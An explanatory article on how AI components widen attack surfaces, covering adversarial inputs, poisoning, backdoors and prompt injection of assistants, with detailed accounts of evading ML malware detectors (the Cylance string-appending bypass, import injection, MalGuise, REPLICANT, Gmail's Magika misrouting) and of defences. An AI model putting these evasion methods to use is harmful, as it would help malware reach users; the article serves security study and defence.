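# Security risks of building AI into malware detectors, autonomous machines and personal assistants

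## How an AI component changes a system's attack surface

Malware scanners, cars, drones and personal assistants all depend on judgements that nobody can write down as a complete set of rules. No programmer can list every form a malicious file may take, or every way a road sign looks in rain. Engineers therefore use machine learning, in which a training procedure adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs fit a collection of examples. An AI component is a learned model that does one job of this sort inside a larger system, such as scoring a file, identifying a road sign or summarising messages.

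A system's attack surface, as defined in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, is the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to get in, have an effect or take data out. Login pages and open network ports are examples. The size of the surface is separate from the number of bugs in the program. *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, compares versions of a system by counting attack opportunities instead, looking at what an attacker could target, through which channels, and with what access rights.

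An AI component adds to a system's attack surface in three places, and it can do so even when all of the system's code is correct. First, some inputs make the model err, and an attacker can search for them. Second, outsiders may have had a chance to write some of the model's training data. Third, the rest of the system acts on the model's output, so whoever controls that output can use the system's authority. A larger attack surface doesn't necessarily make the system less secure, since a malware scanner with a model may also stop files that the old rules let through.

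### Three systems and their entry points

A mail scanner is the simplest case. When a message arrives with an attachment, the scanner passes the file (or a list of its measured properties) to a model, which returns a score for how closely the file resembles known malware. The scanner then delivers the message or holds it back. The attacker wrote the whole input and can usually open an account with the same provider, send files to it and see what gets through. Some models inside scanners only route files. Gmail, for example, uses one to decide which specialised scanner receives a file.

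An attacker has limited control over the input to a car's sign-reading model. Someone at the roadside has to alter the scene, for example by putting stickers on the sign, or send a false signal to the sensor, because they cannot edit the camera's image directly. An altered sign has to fool the model despite changes in distance, angle and light. The model outputs the sign's type and position, and the driving software then decides whether to brake, often before anyone could check the output.

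When a user asks a personal assistant to summarize the morning's mail, the assistant's software combines the messages, the user's request and the developer's standing instructions into one text, which a language model continues. Anyone who knows the user's address can therefore write part of what the model reads. If the software only displays the result, the damage from a manipulated answer is mostly a misleading summary. But many assistants are agents, in which the language model is connected to tools. Its output may be a command to send a mail or open a file, which the software carries out with the user's own permissions. An attacker who hijacks such an assistant can use whatever the user has given it access to.

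The same wrong answer can do little harm or a great deal, depending on what the surrounding software does with it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (AI 100-2), lists output handling among the common practices that expose language-model applications, because software may build a command from the model's answer and run it without human review. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) argues that every design decision that makes an agent more capable than a chatbot also enlarges its attack surface. Memory can carry planted text from one session into another weeks later, and a plan of many steps can do harm even when each step looks authorised. "Every" is probably too strong, since a tool that only tells the time adds almost nothing, but it is hard to dispute that added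 capability tends to enlarge the attack surface.

### Training, scores and thresholds

A model goes through a training stage and then a stage of use, which the NIST taxonomy calls deployment. In supervised learning, the usual method for scanners and sign readers, the developer starts from examples x₁ … xₙ with correct labels y₁ … yₙ, say files marked malicious or harmless. The model is a function f with adjustable numbers θ, its parameters. Training searches for the θ that makes the average loss

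(1/n) · Σ L( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

as small as possible, where the loss L measures how far an answer lies from its label. In use the parameters stay fixed, and the model applies them to inputs that were not among the examples. Nothing in the procedure guarantees a right answer on any particular new input. It rewards being right on average over the examples, and an attacker does not send average inputs.

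The two stages overlap in practice. Malware changes, so detector makers retrain on new files, and an attachment sent today can end up in next month's training data.

A scanner's model gives each file a score, f(x; θ). The system flags the file if f(x; θ) ≥ t, where t is a threshold, and otherwise lets it pass. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the threshold is 0.90, and a malicious attachment scores 0.94. The attacker can get the file through by lowering its score to 0.89, without making it look innocent.

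A malicious file that passes as harmless is a false negative, and a harmless file that the scanner flags is a false positive. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Because harmless files vastly outnumber malicious ones, even a low false positive rate can block many harmless files. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider checks 1,000,000 attachments a day, that 1,000 of them are malicious, and that the scanner wrongly flags one harmless file in a thousand. It will hold back 999 harmless attachments a day, almost as many as the malicious ones it receives. If users complain about lost mail and the operator raises the threshold, more malware can score below it and get through. Vassilev and colleagues note that this kind of detection needs both error rates to be very low, and that trying to achieve both leaves models susceptible to attack.

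The vocabulary fits the other two systems less well. A sign reader typically computes a score for each type of sign and reports the highest, so its mistakes are missed signs, reports of signs that aren't there, and confusions between types. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, outputs one, and repeats. This process doesn't compute how likely it is that an email is an attempt to take over the assistant, unless the designers add a separate model to do so.

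### What the attacker wants and knows

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's aim, and it keeps the classic three aims of computer security:

- **Integrity.** The system produces the output the attacker wants: the scanner passes the malware, or the car takes a stop sign for something else.
- **Availability.** Other people lose the use of the system. An attacker may corrupt a spam filter's training data until it flags so much ordinary mail that its users switch it off, or send inputs that cost the model an extraordinary amount of computation.
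- **Confidentiality.** Information gets out. It may be the training data, the model's parameters or, with an assistant, the mail and files within its reach. Vassilev and colleagues use the word privacy here, as most researchers on attacks against learned models do.

For generative models, which produce text or images, the taxonomy adds a category called misuse, in which the attacker is a user trying to get around the maker's restrictions on the model's output. A prompt that does this is called a jailbreak.

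Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model, including its parameters and training data. Few outsiders have this knowledge unless the maker has published the model, but researchers study the case because it tests a defence against the strongest adversary. A black-box attack does not rely on knowing the parameters. In its strict form, the attacker knows nothing about the model's internals and can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. The taxonomy also includes a grey-box range between the two, which covers, for example, an attacker who knows which properties of a file the model measures but does not know the model's parameters.

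An attacker's method depends on how much the system's output reveals. If the system reveals its score, an attacker can change the input a little, keep the change if the score moves in the desired direction, and repeat. If the system reveals only its verdict, the attacker can start with an input that already gets the desired verdict and change it step by step towards the one they want to send, keeping only changes that preserve the verdict. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. A program that can submit files all day can easily make that many, although a provider can limit queries or watch for suspicious series of them.

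An attacker can also train a substitute model to imitate the target, run a white-box attack on the substitute, and send the resulting input to the real system, which requires little interaction with the target. Inputs that fool one model often fool another, apparently because models that learn the same task have overlapping boundaries between classes. Hiding the model's score therefore slows an attacker but doesn't stop them. Stealing information can also help an attacker compromise integrity, because someone who has extracted a good copy of a scanner's model can test malware against it in private.

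### Adversarial inputs, data poisoning and prompt injection

An adversarial input is an input that somebody deliberately altered so that a trained model misjudges it. The attack, which NIST calls evasion, leaves the model itself unchanged. In the white-box version, the attacker knows the model's parameters and looks for the smallest change δ to the original input x that makes the model put x + δ in a class the attacker has chosen. The attacker uses calculus to work out how a slight change in each element of the input would affect the model's output, takes a small step in the most useful direction, and repeats until the model assigns the input to the chosen class.

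This method suits pictures because a pixel can become slightly brighter without anyone noticing. It is poorly suited to program files because changing one byte may stop the program from running. An attacker who modifies malware can therefore only make changes that leave it working.

In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the data from which the model learns. They may want to make the model worse overall or cause errors only on a few chosen items. They seldom need full control over the training set, and they don't need to control the labels. Vassilev and colleagues give malware classification as the natural example of poisoning without control over labels, known as clean-label poisoning, because anyone can submit files to the platforms that collect malware samples, while antivirus signatures or other outside methods supply the labels.

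A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. An attacker can plant one by poisoning the training data with examples that pair the trigger with the answer the attacker wants, so that the model learns the association. An attacker who controls the training code or the model's parameters can also plant one. To use the backdoor, the attacker must get the trigger into an input after deployment. The model can perform as well as a clean one on inputs without the trigger, so an ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

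Prompt injection is text placed in content that a language model reads, written so that the model treats it as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues attribute it to the fact that these models receive data and instructions through the same channel. They call the attack direct when the user types the text and indirect when a third party plants it in a web page, document or email that the system later fetches. The victim of an indirect attack is often the user. A plain sentence may be enough, without any delicate numerical changes to the input. The attack can work even when the model understands the sentence correctly, because a stranger's text has the effect of an order from the user.

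These names all describe types of attack, and Chu objects to sorting by type alone. Some surveys class both a numerical perturbation and a document planted in an agent's memory as adversarial inputs, although a defender would have to stop the perturbation at the model and the planted document where the system manages its memory. The objection is fair, and the practical answer is to ask what the attacker must be able to write to. An adversarial input requires access to the item being judged, data poisoning requires access to the training set, and indirect prompt injection requires access to any content the system will fetch. Assistants add more places an attacker could write to, such as the agent's stored memory and its add-ons, the third-party packages that give it new abilities.

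### How a learned error differs from a bug

An ordinary software bug makes a program do something its specification forbids. For example, a program that unpacks attachments might write past the end of its allotted memory. A programmer corrects the faulty line and ships a patch, and that particular attack stops working wherever people install the patch.

When a scanner gives a piece of malware a score of 0.89 and lets it through, there may be no faulty line of code to find. The code multiplies and adds exactly as its developers intended. The specification is not much help, because nobody can turn "flag malicious files" into a test that covers every possible file. That is why the developers used machine learning.

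The developers can retrain the model on the offending file with the correct label, but this shifts the decision boundary and may cause the model to misclassify other files. Training on large numbers of adversarial inputs makes a model harder to fool, but Vassilev and colleagues note that it usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. They also point out that outsiders can often audit open-source code for weaknesses but may be unable to audit a model's parameters in the same way, and that widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that modern cryptography often relies on. Without such proofs, defenders adopt most defences because they appear to work, and stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published defences.

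Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack in which somebody types database commands into a form field. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the user's data to the database separately, but language models take in instructions and data as one sequence of text. Designers can mark the untrusted parts or train the model to give them less weight. However, Vassilev and colleagues list no mitigation that protects fully, and they suggest designing applications on the assumption that injections will sometimes succeed.

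AI products also have many ordinary software bugs. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a Trend Micro report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, counted 2,130 AI-related entries for 2025 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities (CVE), 34.6% more than the year before and 4.42% of all entries that year. Trend Micro, a security company, sells protection against such flaws and used a language model to help decide which entries concerned AI, so the totals are approximate. The types of flaw are more informative than the totals. Among the 664 AI-related entries since 2018 that had a recorded type of weakness, the most common were cross-site scripting and code injection, both well known long before language models were built into software.

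A downloaded model can contain both hidden code and a backdoor in its parameters. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* describes model files in pickle, a Python storage format, that carry hidden code which runs as soon as a program loads the file. The paper recommends safer formats such as safetensors. Switching formats protects against the hidden code but does not remove a backdoor in the parameters, because the safer format stores the same parameters.

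## Altering malicious files so that detectors pass them

A static detector assesses a program without running it. Most static detectors first extract features from the file. For a Windows program, these might include the names of its sections (the blocks that hold its code and data), its readable text, and its imports (the operating-system functions it uses). Many features are 1 or 0, indicating, for example, whether the program imports a certain function. The detector puts the features into a fixed-length list called a feature vector, and the model computes a score from it. Some detectors instead feed the file's raw bytes to a neural network, including MalConv, which researchers often use as a test target.

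Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the commercial antivirus program CylancePROTECT scores a file. The program reduces the file to 7,000 features, then multiplies them by three matrices in turn, applying a simple nonlinear function after each. The first two steps each produce 256 numbers, and the third produces a single score. CylancePROTECT doesn't run the file during this process, so text and code that the file would never use can affect the score as much as the parts that do the damage.

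### Evasion as an optimisation problem

Let z be the malicious file, φ(z) its feature vector, f the model and t the threshold. The attacker has a set A of changes they know how to make, and looks for a change T in A such that

f(φ(T(z))) < t, and T(z) still runs and does the same harm as z.

If several changes would work, the attacker prefers one that takes few edits and few queries to the detector. No general procedure can determine whether two programs behave the same way, so attackers mostly make edits that cannot disturb the original code, especially additions.

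The second condition makes altering files different from altering images. Any grid of pixel values is still a picture, but an attacker who computes the best change to a malware feature vector has only a description of the desired program. Changing a feature from 0 to 1 means adding the corresponding code or text to the file, and changing one from 1 to 0 may mean removing a function the malware needs.

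*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) sets four conditions for attacks that alter real programs (the "problem space") rather than just the feature vectors that represent them. The attacker must be able to make the change in practice, the malware must keep its behaviour, the result must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change must survive any cleaning the defender does before scoring. The paper's attack on Android malware automatically produced thousands of altered apps, taking a few minutes each on average.

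Berger (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, found that retraining Android detectors on altered feature vectors gave them little or no protection against altered apps. Retraining on one kind of altered app, however, could help against other kinds.

### A linear example, and weights that cannot be negative

The simplest model is linear. It gives each feature xⱼ a weight wⱼ and adds up the weights of the features that are present, plus a constant b:

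score = b + Σ wⱼ xⱼ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a linear detector flags any file that scores 0 or higher, and that a piece of malware scores 2.0. Certain harmless strings each carry a weight of −0.5 because they were common in the harmless training files. Adding four of them lowers the score to 0, which is still flagged. Adding a fifth lowers it to −0.5, and the file passes with its malicious code unchanged. In a linear model, each string has the same effect whatever else the file contains, so the attacker can start with the most negative weights. In a neural network, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so the attacker has to follow gradients or search for changes that work.

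The attack works only if some weights are negative. If every wⱼ is at least zero, changing a feature from 0 to 1 never lowers the score, so a flagged file stays flagged however much the attacker adds. The same is true of a network with several layers if no layer has a negative weight and the functions between the layers never decrease. *Mal2GCN* (2021) keeps the weights non-negative in a network whose input is a graph of a program's code, by setting negative weights to zero after each pass through the training data. Adding harmless-looking code to malware that this network already detects therefore cannot change the verdict.

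The drawback is that the model can no longer use signs that a file is harmless to lower its score. Consider a backup tool that reads every document on a disk and encrypts it, much as ransomware does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that these traits add 2.5 to its score, while its help text and installer subtract 3.0. An ordinary linear model scores the tool −0.5 and passes it. Without negative weights, the model scores it 2.5 and wrongly flags it as malware. Raising the threshold above 2.5 would let the tool through, but also any ransomware with the same traits.

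How much the non-negative weight constraint reduces accuracy depends on how much the detector relied on signs of harmlessness. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) recommends the constraint particularly for malware detection. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018) starts with a fully constrained network, which completely resists attacks that add features, and then loosens the constraint to try to recover the lost accuracy.

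The guarantee also doesn't apply to an attacker who removes or disguises a suspicious feature. It fails for MalConv because that network first replaces each byte with a list of numbers from a table. A higher byte value does not mean higher numbers in the list, so adding bytes can still lower the score even when all the weights are non-negative. *Mal2GCN* gives this as the reason attacks that append bytes still work on the non-negative version of MalConv.

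### Appended bytes and the Cylance bypass

Appending bytes is the easiest change that leaves a program working. A Windows program file begins with a header that lists which parts the system should load, and Windows normally ignores whatever follows the last listed part, so an attacker can put anything there. *Learning to Look Benign* (Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues, 2026) reviews several versions of this attack. One, aimed at the MalConv detector, uses the model's gradient to choose the appended bytes. Another, GAMMA, injects material from harmless programs into unused regions of the file and balances the chance of evasion against the size of the addition.

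In July 2019 Skylight Cyber, an Australian security firm, showed that a crude version of this worked on CylancePROTECT, a product that companies were using. Its researchers turned on detailed logging, which revealed the score of every file. Scores run from about −1,000 for the most malicious files to +1,000 for the most harmless, the reverse of the formula above. The product stored its encrypted model on the customer's computer. The researchers extracted the model and wrote a small program that called the product's own scoring function, so they could test files at will.

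Among the thousands of lines of code that compute the features, the researchers found a routine that takes every text string in a file, computes its hash (a short numerical fingerprint) and looks the hash up in a large table. A match changes the feature vector. Strings are easy to add to a file, but the table held only hashes, so the researchers still had to find out which strings the model treated as signs of a harmless file.

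Skylight Cyber found its clue in a second mechanism in the product. After the main model scored a file, the software compared the file with a few dozen reference points for known families of programs, and a close match could override the score. One reference point was named after a popular online game. Skylight Cyber guessed that Cylance had added this exception after false positives and had later retrained the main model to accept the game, which would have led the model to treat the game's strings as strong evidence that a file was harmless.

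The researchers bought the game, extracted about 5 MB of strings from its main program and appended them to a copy of Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing Windows passwords. Mimikatz's score rose from −852 to 999. They cut the addition to 60 KB by keeping only the strings whose hashes appeared in the table. They did not try to trigger the exception itself because imitating a reference point would have meant matching thousands of features. Altered hacking tools also ran normally on virtual machines with the product installed, so no other part of it blocked them.

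The method worked on all ten of the most common malware samples for May 2019. For a larger set of 384 malicious files, SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution* reported a success rate of almost 90%, while SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* reported over 83%. Skylight Cyber's own final figure is 88.54%, or 340 files, from a run in which the researchers appended the strings to each file several times. The lower figure probably comes from their first run, when they appended the strings only once, because they report that repetition improved the scores.

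According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the analysis, the bypass and the write-up together took about a week. The firm published on 18 July without warning the vendor, saying it did not consider the bypass a software vulnerability. Cylance, which belonged to BlackBerry, replied on 21 July that the bypass was not universal and affected one component of the product in certain circumstances. It said the parser, which extracts the features, would detect attempts to manipulate them, and the model would detect when certain features carried disproportionate weight. It said it had also removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

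*Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an advisory from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US body that coordinates the handling of software flaws, puts the success rate at about 85%, compared with 50% in Cylance's internal tests. According to the advisory, the difference matters little because an attacker needs little effort at either rate. CERT/CC expected the patch to stop these particular strings and make similar bypasses harder to find, but warned that the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering. It advised vendors to keep signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

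That September, BlackBerry's *bypass remediation independently validated* (2019) reported that SE Labs, a testing firm, had altered common malware with Skylight Cyber's techniques and some others, and that the updated product detected every variation. Skylight Cyber wrote the same month that its bypass still worked on the home edition and that it had been unable to check the business edition. The SE Labs result is good evidence that the fix held against the published attack and close relatives of it, but weaker evidence about features that nobody had tried yet. CERT based its warning on an analogy with image models, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files would constrain attackers more.

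### Added imports

A program's import list is useful to a malware detector because ransomware and a text editor use different Windows functions. But anyone can add imports that the program never uses. Dautartas and colleagues tested how such additions affect a detector they trained on 3,799 Windows programs. Of these, 678 were malware and the rest belonged to five categories of harmless software, such as office tools and security tools. The detector's only features were 2,713 possible imports, each present or absent.

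The detector combined the votes of four classifiers. Some were random forests, which decide by long series of yes-or-no tests and so have no gradient for an attacker to use. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the detector's outputs. This substitute matched the detector closely (84.6% accuracy against 85.3%), and they used its gradients to train a generator. For each malware sample, the generator receives the import list and the harmless category that the sample most resembles. It scores each absent import by how much adding it would help the sample pass for a member of that category. The attack then adds the highest-scoring imports without removing any existing ones.

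The table gives the share of malware the detector still caught, averaged over 20 runs, depending on how the attacker chose the imports.

| Imports added | Chosen by the generator | Most common in the target category | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 75.0% | 83.7% | 87.2% |
| 20 | 30.0% | 69.0% | 87.2% |
| 50 | 5.4% | 49.5% | 85.3% |

The choice of imports mattered a great deal. Adding random ones had almost no effect, so the detector wasn't fooled simply by a longer import list. With 20 additions, 99% of the samples that got through were also classified in the category the attacker had picked. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points at 20 imports. The attacker was also well informed: they knew the features and trained the substitute on the detector's own training data, using the full probabilities that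 the detector assigned to each category.

In a smaller test on real files, the researchers rebuilt the import tables of ten malware programs, adding 50 imports to each and making sure the original calls still reached the right functions. They submitted the files to VirusTotal, a service that scans a file with about 70 antivirus engines. On average, 48.7 engines flagged the originals and 22.3 flagged the altered versions. At least 12 engines still flagged every file. The test had no comparison group of files with rebuilt tables and random imports. Rebuilding a table can by itself break signatures that look for an exact pattern, so some of the drop may have nothing to do with how a model processes imports. Even so, Dautartas and colleagues provide some of the evidence about program files that CERT lacked in 2019.

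### Changes to the control flow

A defender can cut off appended bytes and ignore imports that the code never calls, but changes to the code itself are harder to remove. Earlier attacks replaced instructions with equivalent ones or moved blocks of code elsewhere and linked them with jumps. MalGuise, a more recent attack, changes the control flow, the order in which a program's pieces run, without changing what the program does. It picks one of the program's function calls and replaces it with a jump to a new section at the end of the file. That section contains the original call among instructions that have no effect, followed by a jump back.

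MalGuise chooses which calls to reroute using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries sequences of choices and concentrates on the promising ones. After each trial it gets a score from the detector. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, limited it to six rounds of 40 trials and a 5% increase in file size. It got more than 90% of the malware past MalConv, but only 13% past AdvDA, a detector that its operators update every month to keep up with new malware.

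The gap probably comes more from how AdvDA represents files than from the monthly updates. AdvDA converts each program into an image and scores it with a network first trained on photographs. Li and colleagues suggest that rerouting a few calls changes only scattered spots in the image, which this network tends to smooth over. They suggest that the search therefore gets little useful feedback from the score.

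A white-box attack on the same detector succeeded every time by slightly adjusting every pixel of the image in the direction the gradient indicated. But it produced only an altered image, with no corresponding program, so the 100% success rate measures how fragile the model is. The 13% is closer to what someone with real malware could achieve this way.

### Learned search and substitute models

MalGuise needs a score from the detector, but many products return only a verdict. It also starts from scratch with each new file. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) removes both limitations for Android malware. It uses reinforcement learning to improve a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next action, through trial and reward. At each step, the system either submits the app to the detector or adds one of several thousand code fragments taken from harmless apps. It loses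 one point for every addition and every failed submission, and getting past the detector earns more points than it lost along the way. The system therefore learns which fragments to add and when to submit the app.

The attacker trains the policy on a substitute model and then uses it against the real target, which returns only the label "malicious" or "benign". The experiments used 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024, seven types of classifier and three sets of features. When the substitute and target were the same type but were trained on different apps, the policy got 96.6% of the malware through, using an average of 3.6 queries per app. Across all 1,764 pairings of substitute and target, including pairs that differed in classifier, features and training year, it got 78.8% of the malware through within the limit of 20 queries. The best earlier attack in the comparison reached 65.2%.

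McFadden and colleagues also tested the simpler substitute attack, in which the attacker sends the target a finished file that already fools the substitute. With the same policies, this worked on 43.3% of the malware. A policy that queries the target can add another fragment after each refusal, and it succeeded more often than the finished files after about three queries. A limit on queries therefore helps defenders, but it would have to be very low.

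A baseline that chose at random which fragments to add and when to submit the file still got 59.4% of the malware through. Random additions achieved nothing in the import experiment, but here the fragments all came from harmless apps, so even a random one tends to carry features that make the file look harmless. The attacker could also keep adding fragments and try up to 20 times.

All these rates are for research detectors and for malware that every tested classifier had caught before the attack. The experiments also computed each fragment's known effect on the features instead of rebuilding the app at every step. Commercial scanners usually combine several methods, as Gmail's does, so another method may still catch a file that passes one model.

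### Adversarial training as a defence

The main defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the detector, labels the successful files as malicious and retrains on them. In the notation of the training formula, with x for a feature vector and y for its label, the developer looks for parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ in Δ(x) of L( f(x′; θ), y ) ]

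Here Δ(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the developer considers. The inner step finds the version on which the model does worst, and the outer step adjusts the model to get that version right. Developers cannot compute the inner maximum exactly for programs, so in practice they use an attack tool to approximate it. The protection then depends on the tool and the changes it can make.

McFadden and colleagues measured the first dependence by hardening the same detectors with two different attacks over 15 rounds. In one version, a new REPLICANT policy attacked the detector in every round, and the developers added every successful file from the policy's training to the detector's data. Afterwards, a white-box REPLICANT attack succeeded on 9.9% of the malware on average, and a different attack, called APG, on 16.3%. The other version used APG for the hardening. APG always adds the fragment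 that lowers the detector's score most, so it produces a narrow range of examples. Detectors hardened with APG still let through 35.6% of the malware under APG and 62.4% under REPLICANT. Hardening with REPLICANT worked better, but APG still fooled one of the seven classifiers hardened that way about half the time.

The second dependence was more serious. The researchers hardened the detectors with half of the code fragments and held back the rest. An attacker with the same half succeeded on 8.7% of the malware. The rate rose as the researchers gave the attacker the missing fragments, reaching 91.3% with the full set. Real attackers choose their own edits, and a defender cannot list them all in advance. A model with non-negative weights has an advantage here because its guarantee covers every added feature, including those the developer never thought of.

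In AdvDA, Li and colleagues also found that training a detector against either of two attacks did not protect it against the other. Training on altered images cut the success of the image attack to as little as 3.2%, and training on files altered by MalGuise cut MalGuise's success from 13% to 5.1%. But detectors trained on MalGuise files still failed every time against altered images, which fits Berger's finding that robustness in the feature space and in the problem space are largely separate. Training against small changes to the image also gave poor protection against larger ones.

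Even when hardening works, it can make detectors less accurate and slower to train. In the REPLICANT experiments, the average F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms into one measure of accuracy, fell from 80.4 to 74.8 in the first month of use. Over three years the hardened detectors did slightly better than the originals, perhaps because the altered samples resembled some of the malware that came later. With AdvDA, the drawbacks depended on which files the developers altered. Using MalGuise only on recent malware roughly tripled the training time and barely affected the detection of ordinary malware. Using it on the older training files as well reduced the attack's success a little further, to about 3%, but detection of ordinary malware dropped by 32–44% and each monthly update took 18.4 hours, compared with about 15 minutes for the undefended detector.

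Malware changes, so a hardened detector has to keep learning, but ordinary updates undo part of the hardening. When McFadden and colleagues updated hardened detectors each month with 400 newly labelled apps, accuracy recovered, but the success rate of a white-box attack rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding a round of adversarial training to every update kept the success rate at 0.6% with nearly the same accuracy. The attacks were policies trained at the outset and never updated, so this result may not hold against an attacker who also retrains every month.

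## A weak model inside a larger scanner: the Gmail case

The detectors described so far all judge whether a file is malicious. Gmail's attachment scanner also contains a model that only identifies a file's type, such as PDF, Word document or Windows program. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) showed that fooling this one model could be enough to get a malicious file past the specialised detectors that run after it.

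### How Gmail routes an attachment

Running the most thorough analysis on every attachment would take too much time and computing power, so Gmail scans in stages. It first runs a quick check for the signatures of known malware. If that finds nothing, one or more file-type routers identify the format and send the file to a specialised scanner, because a scanner built for Windows programs is unlikely to detect an attack hidden in a PDF.

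Magika, which Google developed and released as open source in February 2024, is one of these routers. Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Magika* that it reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file. Because it reads 1,536 bytes however large the file is, its processing time is almost constant. A small neural network turns these bytes into a probability for each of 113 file types. The software reports the most probable type among those that reach their own confidence thresholds, or a generic label such as "unknown" if none does.

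### Misrouting with five bytes, and with thirteen

When the study began, Gmail's copy of Magika had the same parameters as the public one. Nasr and colleagues suspected this and confirmed it by sending samples through Gmail and comparing its behaviour with the public model's. They could therefore run a white-box attack on a model inside a commercial product without breaking into anything.

The researchers adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which two of them had helped to design. The original method finds text that misleads a language model when added to a request. The adapted attack computes how strongly each byte affects Magika's answer and picks the most influential positions. It tries other values there, keeps the single replacement that most helps the attack, and repeats the process.

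The test set had 1,130 files, ten of each of the 113 types. In the first experiment, the attack could change any byte, even if the file would no longer open. Changing five bytes made Magika misidentify about 90% of the files, and more than half needed fewer than three changes. Magika reads only a small part of a large file, so five bytes are about 0.3% of its input even when the file is several megabytes. Nasr and colleagues consider that proportion typical of adversarial attacks.

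These files were probably harmless, since they came from Magika's own test data, and Google had left out any VirusTotal sample that an antivirus engine flagged. That shouldn't matter much, because Magika identifies only a file's format.

The second experiment required the altered file to stay valid, a constraint that also applies to function-preserving changes to malware. The researchers changed only bytes that a program ignores when it opens the file, such as comments in PDFs and JavaScript, file names in ZIP archives and text fields in PNG images. With 13 changed bytes the attack succeeded on 90% of files, and with no limit on the number of changes it always succeeded. Office documents needed the most changes. The experiment covered only seven formats, and the proof-of-concept files were the only ones the researchers confirmed still behaved maliciously.

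Both experiments count a wrong file type as a success, but a misidentified file could still reach the right scanner. For example, if Magika mistakes a Word document for a spreadsheet, the file might still go to a scanner for Office documents.

### One PDF sent through Gmail

Nasr and colleagues also tested the whole pipeline, with permission from the Gmail team. They took a malicious PDF from VirusTotal that popular antivirus engines had missed, so that the signature check would not stop it. They then altered it to fool both Magika and older file-type tools and sent it to a second account of their own, and Gmail delivered it.

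They also had to remove the file's extension, because Gmail appeared to send anything named .pdf to the PDF scanner regardless of how Magika classified it, and its interface blocked .exe files. A file without an extension is less useful to an attacker, because the victim's computer may not open it in the right program. This one opened normally in the PDF viewer on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the victim to add the extension back.

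The test shows that the route existed, but one file cannot show how often it would have worked. Nasr and colleagues state that Gmail would send an unaltered file to the right scanner and detect it, but in describing the test they give no result for the same PDF without the changes. Since popular engines had missed this PDF, the right scanner might have missed it too.

### Calculating the effect on the whole chain

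A short calculation shows why a component that never judges malice can matter so much. Let m be the share of malicious files that the router sends to the wrong scanner, r the share that the right scanner catches, and w the share that the wrong scanner catches. The share that gets through is

missed = (1 − m)(1 − r) + m(1 − w) = (1 − r) + m(r − w)

Suppose, hypothetically, that the right scanner catches 99% of malicious files and the wrong one catches 10%. If the router sends 2% of these files to the wrong scanner, the system misses 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.89, or about 2.8%. If an attack raises that share to 90%, the system misses about 81%, even though neither scanner has changed.

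At that point, even if the right scanner caught everything it received, the system would still miss 81% of malicious files, because most never reach that scanner. Improving the wrong scanner would help far more. If it caught 60% instead of 10%, the system would miss about 36%. A designer can limit the damage by giving every scanner some general ability to spot malware, or by sending doubtful files to several scanners, though this takes more computing time.

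The formula leaves out the signature check, which would stop some files earlier, and it assumes that the wrong scanner does equally badly on every misrouted file. Nasr and colleagues do not report Gmail's values for r and w, so nobody can use their 90% to calculate how much malware would have reached users.

### Keeping the deployed model different from the public one

Google could not withdraw a model that people had already downloaded, but it could run a different one in Gmail. Nasr and colleagues then asked how well attacks would transfer to a model whose parameters the attacker didn't have. They assumed the attacker knew the model's design and training method, could collect similar data, and could train substitute models.

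The simplest change is to retrain the same design from a different random starting point. Adversarial files with ten changed bytes, made for one such model, fooled another 35% of the time. But an attacker can train several substitutes and look for changes that fool all of them. As the number of substitutes grew, the success rate approached that of a direct attack on the target.

Changing the architecture (the number and size of the network's layers) reduced transfer further when the attacker had only one substitute. Training substitutes with varied architectures again recovered some of the lost success.

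The researchers next kept the preprocessing secret. Their target model still read 1,536 bytes, but from positions shifted by amounts unknown to the attacker, up to a few hundred bytes. This seriously hindered an attacker with only one substitute model. The success rate rose above 90% when the attacker used up to 4,096 substitutes, each reading from different positions. The attacker could also reduce this work by sending probe files to the target and using its outputs to narrow down the positions.

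Two methods that change how the model is trained did no better. Adversarial training protected the model against attacks that changed up to roughly as many bytes as it had seen changed in training, but attacks that changed more succeeded almost every time. This training also reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when it used ten-byte changes, and to below 90% when it used fifteen-byte changes.

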